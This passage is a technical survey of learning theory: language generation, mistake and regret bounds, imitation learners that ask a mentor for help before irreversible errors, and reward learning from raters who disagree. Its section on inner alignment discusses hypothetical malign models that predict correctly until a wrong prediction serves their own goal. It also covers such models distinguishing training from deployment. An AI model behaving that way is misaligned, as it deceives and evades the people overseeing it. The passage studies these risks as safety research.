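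Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner therefore gives priority to smaller languages. A language is critical if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains them. In step t, the learner finds the last critical language among the first t and outputs an unseen string from it.

Suppose the target is number z on the list. If one of the z − 1 earlier languages lacks a string of the target, that string eventually appears as an example and rules the language out. There are finitely many such languages, so after some finite time they have all been ruled out, and the target is critical from then on. Any critical language further down the list is, by definition, a subset of the target. Once t has also reached z, the learner is therefore using either the target or a subset of it, and every output is valid.

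For example, let language number i be the multiples of i, and let the target be the multiples of 3. If the first examples are 12, 24 and 36, the multiples of 3 are not yet critical, because some of them are not multiples of 2. The learner follows the multiples of 2 and outputs 2, which is a mistake. When an odd multiple of 3, such as 9, appears, it rules out the multiples of 2, and the multiples of 3 become critical and stay critical.

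The learner never detects that it has reached this point, and it may generate strings from ever smaller parts of the target. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most lists, no generator in a large class can both be valid in the limit and produce every unseen string of the target. Both are possible for every countable list if the learner also sees strings marked as invalid.

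### A logarithmic bound without corrections

For a finite list of N languages, *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) limits the total number of mistakes to log2 N. Halving has the same bound, although it relies on corrections. The following argument shows how this is possible in a game where the learner moves first in each round and no example repeats.

The learner gives each language weight 1 and doubles that weight whenever it outputs a string outside the language. A language's weight therefore shows how many mistakes the learner has made if that language is the target. After each example, the learner eliminates the languages that don't contain it. In every round, the learner outputs the unseen string with the largest total weight, summed over the remaining languages that contain the string.

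With this choice, the total weight never grows. Let A be the weight of the languages that contain the next example, and B the part of A that belongs to languages lacking the learner's output. After the round, the total weight is A + B, because B doubles. Before the round, the languages containing the output weighed at least A, because no unseen string belonged to languages with a greater combined weight. The languages lacking the output weighed at least B, so the total was at least A + B. The total starts at N, and the target's weight after M mistakes is 2^M, so M is at most log2 N.

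As with halving, the proof fails if the examples can eliminate every language on the list.

### Finding the best-fitting language

In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) dropped the assumption that the examples come from a listed language. Their examples are independent draws from an arbitrary probability distribution over strings. A language's error is the chance that a draw falls outside it. The first task is to find a listed language whose error is close to the lowest on the list. Error doesn't penalize a language for being too large, so a language containing all strings would have zero error.

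If some language attains the lowest error, the learner can find such a language almost exponentially fast. The usual method, picking the language with the fewest errors on the sample, guarantees a much slower rate, roughly proportional to 1/√n for n examples. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju's method considers only the first f languages, where f grows slowly with n. It picks the last of them whose error on the sample is lower than that of every earlier one by more than 2/f.

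The first language on the list with the lowest error has only finitely many languages before it, all with higher errors, so a fixed gap separates its error from theirs. As f grows, the required margin shrinks below that gap. Later languages are at best equally good, so they are unlikely to beat it by the required margin. The method fails with probability at most 2f × e^(−n/(2f²)). If the best language is among the first 100 and every earlier one has an error at least 4 percentage points higher, then with f = 100 the chance of failure is below 1% after 200,000 examples and below one in a million after 400,000.

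But if 30% of draws fall outside the best language, the learner will soon have found a language that misses 30% of draws.

An infinite list may have no best language. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju construct such a list from strings that pair a whole number with a label. The source labels each number 0 or 1 according to a fixed hidden sequence. Each listed language uses labels of 0 or 1 for the numbers up to some limit and a dummy label, which the source never uses, for all larger numbers. If number w has probability 2^−w, a language that labels only the first ten numbers correctly has an error of about one in a thousand, and one that labels only the first twenty correctly has an error of about one in a million. Every listed language has a positive error, but the errors come arbitrarily close to zero.

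The learner can keep switching to better languages, so its error tends to zero even though each fixed language on the list has a constant, positive error rate. But there is no general guarantee of how quickly the learner's error falls. To improve, the learner needs the labels of numbers it hasn't seen, and those labels could be anything. A source can slow learning by putting more of its probability on rare numbers. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju showed that for any method and any rate that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a source for which the excess error is at least one eighth of that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

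### Generating from an unlisted source

When the target language is on the list, a learner that has identified it can generate valid sentences by choosing any unseen string from it. This fails when the source matches no listed language, because even the best-fitting language may contain infinitely many strings that the source never produces. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju count an output as valid if the source can produce it and it is not in the sample, so errors that occur in the source can be valid outputs.

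Without further assumptions, a learner can fail almost every time. Suppose each string is a whole number followed by one of 100 endings. Each number's ending is chosen at random once, and the source always uses it. The sample reveals only the endings of the numbers that occur in it. To produce a new valid string, the learner has to pick a number that hasn't occurred and guess its ending, so it fails at least 99% of the time. No list of languages helps, and adding more endings brings the failure rate as close to 100% as desired.

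For a finite list of languages, the learner can succeed if the source can produce every string of at least one listed language, even if it also produces any number of strings that belong to none of them. The learner goes through each language's strings in a fixed order until it reaches one that is missing from the sample. It then picks the language with the longest unbroken run of strings in the sample and outputs that language's first missing string.

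Suppose the list contains the even numbers and the multiples of 3, and the source produces all multiples of 3 and all prime numbers. A sample containing 5 fits neither language, so a learner that drops every contradicted language would have none left. The run of the even numbers can never get past its first element, 2, because the source never produces 4. The run of the multiples of 3 keeps growing. Once the sample contains both 3 and 6, this run is longer than the run of the even numbers can ever be, and every output from then on is a valid multiple of 3.

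In a finite list, the runs of all the unsuitable languages stay below some limit, and the chance of an invalid output falls exponentially with the number of examples. In an infinite list, the gaps may occur further and further along, so there may be no such limit. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju constructed a list of this kind. For every deterministic method, there is a source that covers a listed language but on which the method's failure rate keeps returning to about one half or more.

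### Regret measured against the examples

*No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) returns to examples chosen by an adversary and defines a form of regret for them. The learner's regret against a listed language is the number of its outputs outside that language minus the number of examples outside it. If 120 outputs and 100 examples are outside a language, the regret is 20. The aim is sublinear regret against every language on the list. If a language contains all the examples, regret against it is the number of outputs outside it.

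The guarantee therefore weakens as more examples fall outside the intended language. For N languages and T rounds, regret need not exceed √(8T log2 N), which is about 4,900 for eight languages and a million rounds. If 1% of the examples are outside the intended language, the bound allows about 14,900 invalid outputs, the 10,000 such examples plus the regret. As the number of rounds grows, the allowed share of invalid outputs tends to 1%.

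The learner needs no randomness for this, even though the adversary sees each output before choosing the next example. In the prediction game, the same advantage let Cover's adversary force linear regret on any learner. Here the adversary can only show another string, not declare the output invalid, and the learner can choose its output so that no unseen string belongs to languages with more total weight. The learner adjusts these weights rather than eliminating languages, slightly raising the weight of a language that contains the example but not the output and slightly lowering it in the opposite case.

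When few examples are invalid, a bound by Kleinberg and colleagues is better. If k examples are outside the intended language, the number of invalid outputs is at most (1 + 2γ)k + (log2 N)/γ, where γ is a setting of the algorithm between 0 and 3/4. With N = 8 languages and γ = 1/2, the bound is 2k + 6. The bound does not depend on T, so if invalid examples stop appearing, the learner eventually stops producing invalid outputs.

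For infinite lists, Li and colleagues gave bounds in terms of the Littlestone dimension d. If the target is on the list, the number of mistakes is at most of order

d log(1 + T/d),

and in the agnostic setting, regret is at most of order

√(dT log(1 + T/d)).

The first bound is the best possible up to a constant factor, but the best agnostic rate is still unknown. For d = 3, a learner that knows T makes at most 30 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and at most 60 in a million. In the prediction game, where the learner is corrected after each error, it would make at most 3 mistakes however long the game lasted.

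In the prediction game, sublinear regret is possible for exactly the classes with a finite mistake bound. This equivalence also fails for generation. Li and colleagues constructed a list of languages on which a learner makes at most two mistakes if the target is listed, but has a regret of at least T/3 in the agnostic setting. Each language on the list permits all but finitely many whole numbers. It contains each permitted number as a string, and infinitely many strings for each pair of permitted numbers.

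If the target is listed, the first two examples reveal two permitted numbers, and the learner can output strings for that pair forever. In the agnostic setting, the adversary shows one new number per round, which the learner has not yet named. After T rounds, the learner has named at most T pairs. By a theorem about graphs, at least a third of the numbers shown can be selected so that no output pairs two of them. Some language permits these numbers and forbids all others that were shown or named. That language excludes all T outputs but at most two thirds of the examples.

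### A last mistake without few mistakes, and the reverse

In two further cases, Li and colleagues assume that the target is listed, so every example is valid. In the first case, they divide all strings into blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each language leaves out at most one string per block.

If the game is known to last 1,000 rounds, the learner can pick a block of 2,000 strings and output a different unseen one each round. The examples and earlier outputs cannot use up the whole block. At most one of its strings is forbidden, so the learner makes at most one mistake. The same method works for any known number of rounds.

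In an endless game, all of a block's permitted strings eventually appear as examples, so the learner has to keep moving to new blocks. The adversary can make the learner's first output in each new block the forbidden string, so no learner can guarantee that it will eventually stop making mistakes. This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, which applies only to countable collections of languages, because this collection is uncountable.

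The mistakes can still be very rare. A learner that doesn't know the length of the game can use one sufficiently large block up to round 10, another up to round 100, another up to round 1,000, and so on. It makes at most one mistake per block, so at most six in the first million rounds and nine in the first billion.

In the second example, each language omits some finite set of strings and contains all others. These languages can be numbered, so a last mistake is guaranteed. A simple learner numbers all the strings and, in round t, outputs the first unseen string whose number is at least t. If the highest-numbered omitted string is number 5,000, the learner makes no mistakes after round 5,000.

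For any learner and any number of rounds chosen in advance, an adversary can make the learner wrong in every round. The adversary only has to show strings that the learner has not output. After a million rounds, one of the listed languages omits exactly the strings that the learner has output. That language contains every example, so it could be the target, and then all million outputs were mistakes.

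The table shows the worst case for the best learner that knows the number of rounds:

| | At most one forbidden string per block | Finitely many omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Last mistake guaranteed in an endless game | no | yes |
| Mistakes in 1,000 rounds | 1 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes in 1,000,000 rounds | 1 | 1,000,000 |

For someone who will use the learner for a limited time, the first class is far better, even though only the second guarantees that the mistakes will end. That guarantee is of little use to them without a limit on the number of mistakes or on when the last one comes.

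Li and colleagues also consider the blocks when each language forbids only finitely many strings. These languages can be numbered, so a last mistake is guaranteed, and a learner that knows the number of rounds can still make at most one mistake. In an endless game, however, no learner can guarantee a fixed limit on its number of mistakes. Knowing the number of rounds makes no such difference in the prediction game, because the Standard Optimal Algorithm does not depend on it.

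## Learners that ask for help before an irreversible mistake

Most of the bounds so far count mistakes, so they weight all mistakes equally. Suppose a learner makes 100 more mistakes than the best hypothesis over 10,000 rounds, which is a regret of 100. That may be acceptable for a spam filter. But if one of the extra mistakes permanently deletes a company's only records, the regret is still 100, and the low average hardly matters.

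Sublinear regret does not keep the chance of an irreversible error low over a long run. Suppose that errors are irreversible in one round in a thousand, that the best hypothesis never errs in those rounds, and that the learner's extra errors are spread evenly over all rounds. If regret is √T, the learner makes 100 extra errors in 10,000 rounds. It has a 1% chance of erring in each of the 10 dangerous rounds, and so about a 10% chance of at least one irreversible error. In a million rounds it makes 1,000 extra errors. Its chance of erring in each dangerous round falls to 0.1%, but there are 1,000 such rounds, so the chance of at least one irreversible error rises to about 63%.

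Weighting errors by severity does not solve the problem, because regret bounds grow in proportion to the largest possible loss from one error. If an irreversible error counts as 1,000 ordinary ones, a regret bound of 100 becomes 100,000, which still allows 100 irreversible errors.

### Traps and policy regret

A trap is an action with permanent bad consequences. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors that lock behind it. Behind one door every later action succeeds, and behind the other every later action fails. The class contains two hypotheses about which door is good, and one of them is right, so the problem is realizable. Halving makes at most one mistake about the doors, but that mistake ruins every remaining round. Without outside help, no learner can guarantee better than a 50% chance of avoiding it.

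Ordinary regret includes almost none of this loss, because it measures the best hypothesis on the inputs that the learner's own actions produced. The better policy would also fail once the robot is in the bad room, so the regret after 10,000 rounds is 1. Policy regret is 10,000, because it compares the learner with what the best policy would have achieved if it had acted from the start. DAgger's guarantee has the same limitation as ordinary regret, since it measures the best policy on states the learner has visited.

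Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that theories of learners whose actions have lasting effects usually rule out irreversible mistakes by assuming either that every effect is reversible or that the environment resets after each episode. A learner that gets only one attempt needs information it cannot safely get by trial and error, but a mentor who already knows what to do could provide it.

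### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

A learner that always asked its mentor would be safe but useless, so it needs a rule for when to ask. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) propose in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* asks when its leading hypotheses disagree. Each hypothesis is a policy that gives a probability for every action the mentor might take. In each step the imitator does the following:

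1. It weights every policy in a finite or countable class by a starting weight and by how well the policy has predicted the mentor's actions so far, using Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the policies by weight. A policy belongs to the leading set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all policies above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading policy gives, and takes the action with that probability.
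4. With whatever probability is left over, it lets the mentor act and learns from the result.

Suppose three leading policies brake with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%, and otherwise steer. The imitator brakes with probability 60%, steers with probability 10% and asks for help with probability 30%.

If the mentor's own policy is in the leading set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action unaided than the mentor would be to take it. An action's total probability can exceed the mentor's only because the mentor acts whenever the imitator asks for help. If the imitator has a 30% chance of asking at a given step, each action is at most 1.3 times as likely as under the mentor. These factors multiply over a run, so the imitator stays close to the mentor's behavior only if its questions become rare.

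The proof that the mentor's policy stays in the leading set assumes that the policy is in the class. If its starting weight is w and the mentor's actions do come from this policy, the inverse of the weight starts at 1/w and does not rise on average. The chance that the inverse ever reaches 1/α is then at most α/w, just as a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1% chance of ever holding a hundred. With w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the mentor's policy stays in the leading set forever with probability at least 99%. If the class does not contain the mentor's policy, no policy in it has this guarantee.

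Cohen and colleagues prove two further results. The first limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over an endless run, to

A × (24/w + 12)/α³,

where A is the number of possible actions. The probability of asking therefore tends to zero, but there need not be a last question. If it fell as 1/√t in step t, for example, the sum of cubes would be finite, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop asking.

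The second result is that if a bad event would be extremely unlikely with the mentor acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator, apart from the small chance that the mentor's policy leaves the leading set. This guarantee covers traps because it compares the imitator's outcomes with those the mentor's own actions would have led to. It assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it.

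In a simulated test, a travel agent recommended restaurants to three demanding clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The class had 531,441 policies, including the agent's. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit. The proven bounds are far too loose to predict this result. If all policies start with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50. To keep the bound on a bad event below 1%, the mentor's own chance of causing it would have to be less than e^(−10^20). Cohen and colleagues call the strong dependence on w a weakness and suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would usually raise the true policy's weight quickly.

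### Agreement among policies that share a blind spot

When the mentor is outside the class, the imitator can keep making a mistake without ever asking for help. Suppose each of the eight threshold policies gives its usual answer with probability 99% and the opposite with probability 1%, and the mentor answers yes only on 4 and 5. On input 8, all eight policies give yes a probability of 99%. The lowest probabilities for yes (99%) and no (1%) add up to 100%, so the imitator never asks. It answers yes 99% of the time, although the mentor would always answer no. It never learns that yes is wrong, because it receives corrections only when it asks.

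On other inputs the policies may disagree, and then the imitator asks. But if the leading set ever shrinks to a single threshold, the imitator never asks again, because no other policy is left to disagree. If that threshold is c = 4, the imitator will then get 6, 7 and 8 wrong nearly every time.

When the class contains the mentor's policy, agreement among the leading policies is good evidence of what the mentor would do, because the mentor's policy is almost certainly one of them. Otherwise, the leading policies may agree only because they share a limitation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think it plausible that the imitator will still avoid a bad event if the best approximation in the class would avoid it, but they do not prove this. Even if they are right, this would not help on input 8, where every policy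 in the class errs.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues measure safety by the chance of catastrophe over all rounds. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. A learner that is 99.99% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's, and the aim is for regret to tend to zero while the learner asks for help only rarely. The learner never observes the payoffs, only the mentor's action when it asks.

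The learner can infer something about situations in which it has not asked for help only if they are linked to situations in which it has. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. The extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two inputs, for some constant L.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if questions become rare, the worst-case regret tends to 1, so the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. Their proof divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, with the highest risk in the middle of the section. A learner that knows the safe action in one section still can't tell which action is safe in the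 next.

Suppose L is 1 and there are 30,000 sections, a million rounds with random inputs, and 1,000 questions. The learner never asks a question in at least 29,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there. It guesses wrong in about 480,000 rounds, each with an average catastrophe risk of one in 120,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the rounds is about 2%.

A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if an adversary chooses the distributions that inputs are drawn from but cannot concentrate them too heavily on a few points. The learner runs exponential weights over the policies in the class. It asks the mentor for help with a fixed probability in each round and updates the weights only after these random queries. It also asks before taking an action if the current input is too far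 from every recorded input on which the mentor took that action.

In an example with eight policies, inputs between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a million rounds, the learner asks at random in one round in ten and accepts a distance of up to 0.0001. If one of the eight policies is the mentor's, the learner departs from the mentor at most about 416 times in expectation. Each departure adds a risk of at most 0.0001, so the total added risk is at most about 4%. As the number of rounds T grows, with suitable settings, the bound on regret falls as T^(−1/3) and the share of rounds in which the learner asks falls as T^(−1/6), ignoring logarithms.

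Progress is much slower when inputs have many features. With n features, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of questions as T^(−1/(4n+2)):

| Features | T^(−1/(2n+1)) for a million rounds | T^(−1/(4n+2)) for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The full bounds multiply these numbers by constants and logarithms, so for a system with a hundred features they are useless at this length.

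If the mentor is outside the class, the learner can depart from the mentor k more times than the 416, where k is the number of times the best policy departs from the mentor. If k is 1% of rounds, that allows 10,000 more departures. Each carries a risk of up to 0.0001, so the risks can add up to 1, and the bound no longer rules out certain catastrophe. The bound on questions also weakens, because it includes the number of departures.

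But the distance check still works when the mentor is outside the class, because it uses the mentor's recorded actions, not agreement among policies. Suppose the learner accepts a distance of up to 2 in the threshold example. When input 8 arrives, every policy outputs yes, but the nearest input on which the mentor said yes is 5, so the learner asks. It has to ask again whenever 8 returns, because no policy in the class gives the right answer. On 6 and 7 the learner may follow c = 4 and err, and it then relies on the similarity assumption to limit the damage.

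That assumption excludes some of the most worrying cases. If any departure from the mentor causes catastrophe, the learner must make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general if the learner rarely asks for help, even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs. Their measure of regret also scores the mentor on the inputs the learner met, so a robot that wandered onto a cliff path would be compared with a mentor on the same path, not with one who had stayed away. An open problem posed in the 2024 paper is to extend the work to a single attempt in a world with irreversible actions, where the learner must also earn a high reward.

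### How many questions safety requires

Cohen presented the disagreement rule in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The inner alignment problem is that a training process may select a model that performs well but has its own goal. Such a malign model might predict correctly until a wrong prediction would serve its goal. If the imitator asks for help whenever the leading models disagree, one leading model that still predicts correctly is enough to block the wrong prediction.

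In the comments, Paul Christiano pointed out that this protection can require as many questions as there are hypotheses. A simple example is the class of rules that each output yes on exactly one input. Halving makes at most one mistake on this class, but a learner that must avoid that mistake has to ask about almost every new input, because the one rule that outputs yes there might be correct. With a million rules, it may need 999,999 questions.

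For a mentor who never acts at random, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that requires fewer questions. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a starting weight of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have at most ε. The learner acts without asking if all remaining hypotheses agree, or if those favoring one answer outweigh the others by more than ε, a margin that malign hypotheses alone cannot produce. The number of questions is of order log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, the learner asks roughly a thousand questions, whereas asking at every disagreement could take up to a million.

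Christiano accepted that this settled the number of questions in the simplified case, but thought ε/δ might be 2^100 or more, which would make the rule unusable. Cohen expected a much smaller ratio, arguing that an honest model should be simpler than a malign one because the malign model has to work out the right answer before deciding whether to give it. Christiano replied that a short program can generate a more complicated one and then run it, so a part need not be simpler to specify than the whole. Neither had a proof about realistic models, and even a small ratio would help only if the true hypothesis were in the class.

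### The dispute over realizability

In the post, Cohen explicitly assumes realizability, but argues that this assumption is less demanding for an imitator than for a learner that has to model the whole world, including itself, because an imitator can be larger than the person it models. This argument removes one theoretical obstacle, but it does not show that any particular hypothesis class contains an exact model of a person.

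Evan Hubinger first objected that the post assumed the problem away, but withdrew the objection after others clarified that the Bayesian calculation represented the training process, not the trained model. Hubinger still thought most of the danger came from the ways ordinary training differs from ideal Bayesian learning. Training a neural network produces one model, not a ranked list of models that can be compared. Kosoy answered that the problem exists even for ideal Bayesian learners, so solving it for them is progress, and that any effective learning algorithm should approximate an ideal Bayesian learner.

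Kosoy suggested training a network in many artificial environments, with a reward for accurate predictions and none for asking for help. If the real world is like another draw from the same collection, the network cannot distinguish training from real use, and its behavior in training is good evidence about its later behavior. Hubinger thought that any competitive model would be able to distinguish the two, for instance from text on the internet. Kosoy took this as an objection to realizability rather than to the Bayesian idealization.

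Hubinger and Kosoy had meant different things by "realizability". Hubinger meant only that the true model has some positive starting weight, a condition that does not stop training from finding a deceptive model first. Kosoy meant that one can treat the real environment as a draw from the learner's starting distribution. Hubinger agreed that under Kosoy's definition the difficulty lay in realizability, and doubted that the assumption would apply in practice.

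Abram Demski raised a related objection in an exchange with Cohen under Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). Suppose no hypothesis captures every quirk of the person being imitated. An honest model predicts her taste in flowers well, and a malign one predicts her taste in butter well. If butter becomes important for a while, the honest model loses weight and may drop out of the leading set. After only 20 choices to which the honest model gives 50% each and the malign one gives 99% each, the honest model's weight relative to the malign one falls by a factor of about 850,000. When the true policy is in the class, α/w limits the chance that its weight collapses this way, but the limit doesn't cover a policy that is only a good approximation.

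Cohen replied that for every malign model that contains knowledge about butter, there should be an honest one with the same knowledge, so the outcome still depends on the relative weight of honest and malign models. An intelligent learner could also form new hypotheses that combine both pieces of knowledge. This argument is reasonable for a learner that searches its class thoroughly but, as Cohen acknowledged, a search that uses less computation might find the malign version and miss the honest one.

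They also disagreed about whether a mentor could always respond usefully. A driver who suddenly has to take over a car may crash it, and an imitator that has learned from such moments will crash too. Cohen proposed alerting the driver a few seconds before the imitator is likely to ask for help, though this would cause some false alarms.

Kosoy's own approach to the missing true hypothesis, infra-Bayesianism, weakens realizability. A hypothesis may describe only some features of the world, and the learner prepares for the worst case among the possibilities it leaves open. The class then needs to contain a true description, but that description can be partial. For the target "yes only on 4 and 5", no threshold is right everywhere, but the partial hypothesis "no on 1, 2 and 3" is true. A learner that relied on it could safely answer those three inputs on its own, but it would still need help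 with the other five.

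## An assistant judged by people who disagree

The imitator that asks for help has one mentor with one policy, so it always has a definite answer to copy. Developers of AI assistants usually rely on many people, called raters, who mark answers as good or bad or pick the better of two. Suppose 70% of raters think the right answer to some question is yes and 30% think it is no. If a randomly chosen rater marks each attempt, "yes" gets a bad mark 30% of the time and "no" gets one 70% of the time. No possible rule does better than always answering "yes" to this question, so a larger hypothesis class doesn't help. Answering "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, to match the raters, is worse, as it was with two constant predictions.

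Whether the mistakes can end depends on what the developer wants. If the target is the majority answer, the minority's marks are noise, and a learner can stop making real mistakes even though the minority keeps marking some of its answers wrong. If the developer wants answers that every rater approves of, no rule can produce them, so there is no target to learn.

### Treating the minority as noise

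Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound for the first case. Some hypothesis in the class gives the majority answer on every input, and each label independently contradicts that hypothesis with probability at most γ, where γ is below one half. A true error is a departure from that hypothesis, whatever mark the rater happened to give. With N hypotheses, the expected number of true errors is at most

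ln N / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))).

| Largest minority, γ | Factor that multiplies ln N | Limit for 8 hypotheses | Limit for a million hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 16 | 103 |
| 0.30 | 12 | 25 | 165 |
| 0.40 | 49 | 103 | 684 |
| 0.49 | about 5,000 | about 10,400 | about 69,000 |

(The paper rounds the factor for 0.25 up to 8.)

Exponential weights with a fixed learning rate achieve this bound. For γ = 0.3, each error should cut a hypothesis's weight to about 0.655 of its previous value. When a wrong hypothesis disagrees with the target on an input, the rater sides with the target with probability 0.7, which multiplies the wrong hypothesis's weight relative to the target's by 0.655. With probability 0.3 the rater sides with the wrong hypothesis, which multiplies this ratio by 1.527. On average the ratio is multiplied by 0.7 × 0.655 + 0.3 × 1.527, or about 0.917,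 so the wrong hypothesis loses about 8.3% of its relative weight per disagreement. The factor of 12 is 1/0.083.

The bound does not depend on T, so for a finite class the learner eventually stops making true errors, with probability one. The halving algorithm would fail here because it deletes the target the first time a minority rater marks it wrong. If every input splits the raters 70 to 30, the target has less than a 3% chance of remaining after ten rounds.

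The guarantee is weaker for infinite classes, because the bound has d ln T in place of ln N. Ben-David and colleagues showed that for some classes, every learner makes on the order of d ln T true errors on some sequences. So when labels are noisy, a finite Littlestone dimension no longer guarantees a last mistake, even if the target is in the class.

A developer would have trouble seeing any of this from the marks alone. Over 10,000 rounds with eight hypotheses and a constant 70–30 split, a perfect assistant collects about 3,000 bad marks and the learner at most about 3,010. If eleven raters judged each input and the majority verdict were used, that verdict would be wrong only about 8% of the time, and the factor would fall from 12 to about 2.2.

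The developer decides whether to call the minority's marks noise, though, and nothing in the labels can justify that decision. On a medical question, the 30% might be the doctors among the raters. If the developer wanted the doctors' answer, the learner would settle on the wrong one just as quickly, and more ratings from the same population would only make it favor that answer more strongly.

### Can the raters be brought to agree?

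Some disagreements disappear when people share what they know. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this could take. N participants, who may be people or AI systems, start with different information and beliefs about M objectives. They exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them are within ε of each other in how well they expect each objective to be met. In the worst case, every procedure needs a number of bits of at least the order

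M N² log(1/ε),

even if all participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Going from 10 participants to 1,000 multiplies this bound by 10,000. Nayebi concludes that developers should seek consensus on a short list of values instead of trying to encode everything people care about.

The bound comes from specially constructed cases, so ordinary disagreements may take much less communication to settle. But the model optimistically assumes that all participants are estimating the same objectives. Nayebi gives procedures by which they eventually agree, but further messages would not help two raters who understand each other perfectly and still want different answers.

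### A preference cycle

When raters compare two answers at a time, they can disagree in a way that leaves no best answer. Suppose three equally large groups rank the answers A, B and C as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, each a majority of two thirds. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each rater's preferences are consistent.

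Developers commonly turn comparisons into a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe the standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) is the score of answer a, raters prefer a to b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

For this to equal two thirds, the scores must differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle add up to about 2.08, so A would have to score 2.08 more than itself. Giving up the exact proportions doesn't help, since A would still have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

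The same kind of contradiction showed that no line fits the four points in the perceptron example. A reward model with a separate score for each answer is a linear classifier of pairs. If a perceptron starts with all scores at zero and is trained on the three majority verdicts in turn, it gets all three wrong, and its corrections bring the scores back to zero, so every later pass repeats the same mistakes.

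The best ranking, for example A, B, C, gets one pair in three wrong. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the reward model with the lowest log-loss gives all three answers the same score, as if the raters were indifferent, even though each of them has a strict order of preference.

If raters never compare C with A, the scores fit the remaining data perfectly, with A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. The model then predicts that raters would prefer A to C 80% of the time, but two thirds of them prefer C. Leaving out a different pair puts a different answer on top, so the winner depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

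A richer class does contain the pattern. There are eight ways to assign majority winners to the three pairs, and six are rankings while two are cycles. With all eight in the class, predicting the majority's choice becomes realizable. Halving then makes at most three mistakes, compared with two for the class of rankings.

But the assistant has to give an answer, and a correct table of pairwise preferences does not determine which one. For each of the three answers, two thirds of raters prefer one particular alternative. Choosing among the three at random would at least ensure that no fixed alternative beats the assistant's answer more than half the time. That may be a reasonable policy, but the developer has to choose it, because it does not follow from the preferences.

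The cycle would do no harm if the assistant could tell which group a user belonged to and each user cared only about their own answer, because everyone could then have their first choice. In the game, this means the developer adds the user to the input, which makes the target a single rule again. This doesn't work when the groups have to share one answer, such as the wording of a public notice.

### When the model cannot express the reward

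Training can go wrong even when one reward fits all the raters. The usual method fits a reward model, then uses reinforcement learning to increase the reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and takes less computation. It defines an answer's implicit reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the original, and trains the new model so that these rewards predict the raters' choices.

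The two methods agree if the model can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. Real networks have far too few parameters for that, so the true reward may not be among the implicit rewards the model can produce. Gopalan and colleagues proved that DPO then finds the implicit reward closest to the true one, weighting each pair of answers by how often raters compared it.

Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It can make the first answer more likely than the third only by making the second less likely than the third. The raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the data are unlimited, but nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ, which makes the second answer,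 the best one, less likely.

Setting β to 1 gives the following results:

| Training | First answer (reward 2) | Second answer (reward 3) | Third answer (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly comparing first and third | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly comparing first and second | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Two-stage method | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

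DPO can therefore leave the model worse than it was before training. More data of the same kind would not help, nor would a better optimizer, since the optimizer in the example is already perfect.

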